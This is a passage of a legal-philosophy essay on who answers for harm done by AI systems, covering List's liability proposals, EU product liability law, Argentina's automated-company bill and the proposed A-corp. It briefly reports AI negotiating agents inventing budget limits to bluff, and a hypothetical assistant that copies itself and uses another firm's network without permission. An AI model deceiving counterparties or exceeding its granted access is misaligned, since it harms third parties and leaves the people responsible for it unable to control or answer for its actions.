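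This matters less if, as List holds, people answer for a system because of their roles and not because they are part of it. A hospital that uses a tool has authorised its use, and the developer has designed it. The law therefore has several parties it could hold liable, but List offers no rule for how a court should divide liability between the hospital and the developer. He could accept that a company will usually be liable, since his proposal adds the requirement that the company agree to this before anyone uses the system.

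Da Silva would prefer no-fault insurance, which would compensate every patient harmed by medical AI without making anyone liable. Such schemes may not be possible in every field, but Da Silva argues that one workable example is enough to show that List's condition should not apply to all high-stakes settings. That seems right if the condition always requires someone to be liable. But if insurance replaced liability altogether, a developer could release a careless product and let the fund pay, which is close to the abuse List wants to prevent. So the scheme would have to charge more for tools with worse records and leave developers liable for negligence.

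Rules could also differ between settings. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper match the rule to how transparent, supervised and predictable a system is, according to the abstract of their paper on Legal Theory Blog (*Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency*, 2026). Their options range from ordinary fault-based liability to strict liability and prohibition.

### Does the law need moral agency?

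In a footnote, List quotes a referee's suggestion for another way to close the gap, without taking a position on it. Courts judge negligence by an objective standard, regardless of the defendant's state of mind, so an AI system with no grasp of morality could still act unreasonably. If it did so while serving the purposes of the firm that deployed it, the firm could be vicariously liable, as an employer is for an employee. In the trading case, a reasonable trader would have stopped selling, so the fund would have to pay even though its staff had been careful.

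This would also substantially address the worry about incentives. The hospital would pay for the tool's mistakes only when a competent doctor would not have made them, so the same standard would apply to the tool and to doctors. It might not remove the problem completely, because a tool could make fewer but stranger mistakes than doctors do.

Gervais and Nay develop this approach in detail. They separate the question of whether an AI system is a legal person from the question of whom the law should attribute its behaviour to. American statutes already allow "electronic agents" to form contracts that no human has reviewed, and these contracts bind whoever deployed the software. Under *respondeat superior*, employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. Gervais and Nay would apply this rule to AI systems, and they argue that a firm that gives a system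 a broad task takes on a correspondingly broad risk. Matthias and Sparrow thought a machine's autonomy weakened the case for holding people responsible, but under this approach it increases the firm's liability.

Gervais and Nay also ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence between two AI agents with opposing goals. The agents bluffed, for example by inventing budget limits, although their instructions did not mention such tactics. A firm is generally bound by misrepresentations that its agent makes within the scope of its authority, and Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to an AI negotiator. Their experiment covers only one artificial setting, but it makes it harder for a firm to argue that it could not have foreseen such behaviour.

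The analogy with employees is imperfect. An employee who negligently injures someone has broken their own duty, and the employer is liable for that breach. An AI system that is not a legal person has no duties to break, so a court would have to treat its conduct as if it were wrongful. Gervais and Nay would not find this very troubling, since courts already use legal fictions to attribute intentions to companies. They are more cautious about criminal law, because punishment implies blame. They would prosecute people who recklessly deploy dangerous systems, but only as a last resort.

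Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, also separates legal from moral agency, and notes that List is mainly concerned with moral agency. Fourie defines legal agency as the ability of legal persons to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. A company can do this but a newborn baby cannot, although both are legal persons. Fourie suggests that we might consider legal agency for very capable AI systems whose behaviour nobody can adequately trace to a particular human decision. This would supplement, not replace, the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers.

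The remark about List is only partly a criticism, because neither liability transfer nor strict liability requires an AI system to be a moral agent. Fourie's suggestion also goes further than compensation requires, because if a court can treat the trading system's sales as the fund's own conduct, it can order the fund to pay without giving the system legal standing. Prevention is the better reason to want a machine to have moral agency, since a system that could recognise that its selling was wrong might stop.

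### What European law supplies

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, is the closest counterpart to List's strict liability. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December.) The regulatory news service DataGuidance reports that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers under the directive. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* (2024) says that "there is always a business within the EU that can be held liable". List wanted legal representatives for much the same purpose.

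The directive's preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU, describes liability without fault as "the sole means of adequately addressing the problem of fair apportionment of risk" in modern technological production. Da Silva thinks almost the opposite. When a tool changes after sale, the directive can keep its manufacturer liable for later defects if they come from updates within the manufacturer's control.

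According to the European Parliament's summary, victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. They can ask for access to the manufacturer's evidence, and the National Law Review reports that courts may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. List's version would make owners or operators liable for any harm the system did. The difference matters in the medical case, because a tool that is more accurate than doctors will still misdiagnose some patients without necessarily being defective. The directive also would not help the pension funds in the trading case, because it covers damage to natural persons, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains.

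The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would mainly have helped victims prove their claims. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that it would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality, making it easier for victims to show that an AI system had caused their loss. Courts could also have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. This would have complemented the ethical black box, because victims need access to its recordings to use them as evidence. In 2020 the Parliament had asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI, which is closer to List's fallback. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw its proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission formally withdrew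 it that October.

Neither directive would have required a licence. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it sets requirements for AI systems in advance, according to how much harm they could do. But as Gervais and Nay point out, it largely leaves liability to other laws, whereas List wants regulators to settle who will answer for a system before they let anyone use it.

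## Should AI systems be legal persons, as corporations are?

Under all the rules discussed so far, a human or a company is liable for what an AI system does. The law could instead hold the system itself liable, as it does with companies. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. List accepts that legal personhood for AI may sound preposterous, but thinks a few distinctions could make the debate somewhat less heated.

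### Rights that serve others

The first distinction is between legal and moral rights. People living under a dictatorship have weaker legal rights than people in a democracy, but the same moral rights, even if their government ignores them. Personhood can also be legal or moral. A legal person has a set of legal powers, permissions and responsibilities, while a moral person matters in itself, so a company can be a legal person without being a moral one.

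List then distinguishes rights by what justifies them. Derivative rights are given to an entity because this serves others, not because the entity matters in itself. His example is a university, which can own buildings, employ staff and sign contracts. The law allows this because society wants what universities do, and they could not do it without these rights. Human rights are non-derivative, because they rest on the moral importance of the people who have them.

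List proposes that companies and AI systems may have legal personhood and derivative rights, but not full moral personhood or non-derivative rights. He argues that the decision to grant legal personhood or derivative rights should depend on whether it promotes the interests of those who matter in themselves, meaning humans and perhaps other living creatures. In 2021 he suspected that granting them to AI systems would not promote those interests while the systems had only limited autonomy and limited capacities as agents. He thought this could change as their autonomy and capacities increased.

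AI systems are much more autonomous now, but that alone does not meet the test. In our trading example, the fund already owns the bonds, signs the contracts and can be sued. Making the system a legal person would help the pensioners only if they could then recover money they couldn't get from the fund. So we have to compare personhood with the next best arrangement, which is usually a company that uses the AI system as a tool. List doesn't spell out this comparison or say how to weigh conflicting interests, such as lower prices for many customers against uncompensated losses for a few victims.

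The answer can also differ from one right to another. A legislature could let an AI system sign contracts without letting it pay for political advertising. List mentions *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court decision that gave companies broad rights to spend money on political speech, and asks whether AI systems should have such rights. He cites Solum's 1992 point that free speech for AI would be easy to justify if it had the best consequences for humans, perhaps by producing useful information. The same reasoning would easily justify refusing that right if the systems mostly produced propaganda.

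### Why some rights require consciousness

List thinks AI systems could in principle become moral agents, so he needs a reason to withhold non-derivative rights from them. If moral status depended on the capacity to act and judge, a machine as capable as a human would have the same status. He argues that reserving that status for humans would be arbitrary and would exclude the great apes. He proposes that an entity can have non-derivative rights only if it has subjective experiences, or at least the potential for them. He includes potential to cover babies and comatose patients who may wake up. He allows that consciousness may not be enough by itself.

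It follows that an entity can be responsible without mattering morally in its own right. A company, or perhaps a future AI system, could be responsible for a great deal and still have no moral claim on us. Newborn babies matter morally even though they are not responsible for anything.

List denies that present AI systems are conscious. He relies on an empirical premise from integrated information theory, one of several competing theories of consciousness. The premise is that consciousness occurs only in systems that integrate information very tightly, with massive internal feedback of the kind found in the mammalian cortex. Companies and conventional computers have nothing like this. List says the premise is not a conceptual truth, so new evidence could overturn it.

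Much depends on whether the theory is right. It ties consciousness to a machine's physical workings rather than its program, so a language model could discuss ethics brilliantly and still have no more experience than a spreadsheet on the same computer. A theory that ties consciousness to what a system does with information might give a different answer. List says that projects to simulate a human brain could have serious ethical implications if they succeeded, but if consciousness depends on physical feedback, even a perfect simulation on a conventional computer would not be conscious. His other example, computers with brain-like hardware, fits the theory better.

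In *The Rights Monster*, a working paper against AI personhood, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) agree that human-like rights require consciousness and that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They add that even if the most advanced systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, and that the systems' increasingly swarm-like nature makes this problem worse. If a thousand copies of a model work on a task for an hour and then disappear, it is unclear which of them, if any, would hold a right.

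### Electronic persons

Legal personhood does not require consciousness. A 2017 European Parliament report, which List quotes, proposed for practical reasons that the European Commission explore making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". One commentator explained that such robots could carry their own insurance and be liable for damage, but could not marry or claim human rights. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were merely trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines.

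List replies that directors, managers and employees are still responsible for their own parts in what a company does, even though the company is a legal person. Similarly, if an AI system were a legal person, its operators, makers, owners and regulators would still be responsible to the extent of their roles.

List is right that one party's liability need not cancel another's. But his reply works best for people who did something wrong, and in a true responsibility gap everyone involved may have taken proper care. The electronic person would then have to pay any damages that they did not. Corporate personhood also usually limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, however much the company owes. In the interview with Franklin and Rachman, List describes the limited liability company as one of the big innovations in economic history, "while also having downsides." If a manufacturer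 owned an electronic person on similar terms, Sharkey would be partly right, because the manufacturer could avoid paying for the accidents that strict liability is meant to cover, though it would still be liable for its own negligence.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has proposed something closer to List's template, in which the legal person is a company and the AI system runs it. On 29 May 2026, it sent Congress a bill to reform companies law. According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a company could do business through AI agents or other autonomous algorithms without any employees, as long as its name included "Automated".

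Accounts of the bill differ on how far companies could operate without people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reported that the bill required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. But El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) says that much of the debate was about whether some organisations could run almost autonomously. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told the Senate in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Senator Daniel Bensusán, vice-chair of the committee examining the bill, objected that nobody would answer for any harm they did, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026).

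In August the government made some concessions. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible natural or legal person, and that its management would have to include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. El Día concluded that this rules out a company with no human participation. But if the responsible person can be another company, the only party responsible for the automated company might be a second company with very little money. The bill was still in committee on 20 August. On 29 August, Beraza (2026) reported in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* that the government was negotiating changes to get the votes it needed.

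The amended plan does better on List's test than one under which nobody answers for an automated company, because a person or well-funded firm agrees beforehand to do so, which is close to his liability transfer. The benefit to the public is less clear, because an ordinary company can already use AI agents for much of its work. Founders would save the cost of employing people, but some of those people could have noticed mistakes.

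Some American states have passed statutes against AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Such bans fit List's verdict of 2021, and they do little harm as long as personhood would bring few benefits. But they cover all AI systems, whereas List thinks the answer depends on what the systems can do and whom their rights would serve. The bans may also be easy to avoid. If a state let AI agents run a company, the company would be the legal person, so a law that only denied personhood to AI might not apply.

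### A company as an identity for AI agents

Using a company also helps with a problem that List does not emphasise in his comparison. It is often unclear where one AI system ends and another begins, and a court can't penalise an AI until it knows how many there were. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a network-mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one was responsible.

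Arbel and colleagues say the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification traces each action to a human, much as banks must know who is behind a transaction. "Thick" identification picks out lasting agents with coherent goals of their own, because penalizing the wrong agent will not deter the one that did the harm.

They propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes as "Owned by humans, run by AIs." It would work like this:

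1. Identifiable human owners set up a company that can hold property, make contracts and be sued.
2. The owners give an AI manager a secure digital certificate. Nothing counts as an act of the company without it.
3. The manager can give other AI agents limited permission to act for the company.
4. If the company does harm, its victims can sue it and claim damages from its assets. The owners may also be responsible if they could reasonably have averted the harm.

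This is one answer to List's question in the interview about what a court could take from an AI system. The assets should also affect how the AI agents behave. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so an AI manager would have reason to avoid lawsuits and to share control only with agents with the same goals. A-corps that failed to do this would eventually run out of resources, and the survivors would tend to act as coherent agents.

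The argument is about derivative rights, as List's test requires, and Arbel and colleagues say it does not depend on AI systems being conscious. Whether A-corps would pass the test depends on incentives that nobody has tried out on such companies. Bankruptcy could take a long time to remove a badly run A-corp, which could do a lot of damage first. An AI agent whose only goal was to finish a short task would also have little reason to protect assets it would never use.

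Even if the incentives worked, an A-corp might respond only to the threat of losing money, in which case it would not be conversable. List's licensing proposal would then still require someone to accept liability for it in high-stakes settings.

### Thin funding and shared faults

An A-corp can fully compensate its victims only if it has enough money. If one AI-run company holds $10 million and causes $10 million of harm, its victims can recover everything. If its owner had instead split the business among 100 companies holding $50,000 each, and one of them caused all the harm, the victims could recover only $50,000, unless a court let them claim from the owner or the other companies. If all 100 companies used the same faulty model and each caused $100,000 of harm, the victims could recover half of the same $10 million total.

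| | Total harm | Assets available | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company holding 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | 100% |
| 100 companies, one causes all the harm | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 companies, each causes an equal share | 10 million | 5 million | 50% |

Splitting the business also weakens deterrence. If a safety test cost 200,000 dollars and was certain to prevent 10 million dollars of harm, the single company would save money by paying for it. A company with 50,000 dollars couldn't afford the test, and it would have only 50,000 dollars to lose by skipping it.

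Human-run groups can already put risky activities into separate subsidiaries, so this problem is not unique to AI. But a subsidiary normally needs people to run it, whereas an owner can copy an AI manager very cheaply. Copying also makes penalties less effective, because if a court bankrupts one of the 100 companies, the other 99 can keep using the same faulty model.

List's requirement of assets, guarantees or insurance would deal with much of this. A regulator could make each of the 100 companies insure itself against 10 million dollars of harm. This insurance would be fairly cheap if the companies' accidents were independent, because few would have one in any given year. But a fault in a shared model could cause 100 such accidents at once, costing 1 billion dollars in total. Insurers would therefore have to consider how many companies used the same model, and keeping the model's developer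 liable for its faults would help. Without such rules, splitting the business would benefit the owner at the victims' expense, so these companies would fail List's test.

### Companies act through people

A company acts through people, and the law can usually reach them as well as the company's money. An employee can refuse an order, warn a regulator or give evidence, and prosecutors can charge a director who commits a crime. Arbel and colleagues cite a Delaware law that requires directors to be natural persons. An A-corp would have human owners, but perhaps nobody would know what it was doing from day to day.

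This is a serious difficulty for the corporate template. List is right that a company can be liable when none of its members is. But corporate liability developed for organisations made up of people, who could often prevent the harm or answer for their part in it. If AI agents replace those people, the owners of an A-corp can only partly fill their role. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted, but in a responsibility gap there may be little they could reasonably have done.

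Hoel and Aguirre conclude that personhood for the most advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They recommend control by natural persons, registration and readable decisions, among other things. These recommendations are partly compatible with A-corps, whose owners would have to be identifiable. The main difference is that the owner of an A-corp would not have to control it and could leave every decision to its AI manager.

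Control by a natural person could mean that someone sets the company's limits, reads its records, has the power to stop it, and is liable for failing to do so. It can't mean approving every decision, for the reasons Buddeberg gave about time and understanding. On List's test, an AI-run company with such a person and enough insurance is easier to justify than one with only a passive owner. A company controlled this way would need fewer employees than an ordinary company, though more than Argentina's original bill seemed to require.

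Hoel and Aguirre also warn against a slippery slope. Under List's distinctions, giving an AI system the right to own property does not commit us to treating it as a moral person. But rights can expand for other reasons, as *Citizens United* illustrates. An AI-run company with money and the right to political speech could campaign for further rights, whether or not these served anyone else. Under List's test, legislators should refuse, but they might find it difficult to withdraw rights from companies that had become rich and useful. They would be safer starting with a few commercial rights that expire unless renewed.
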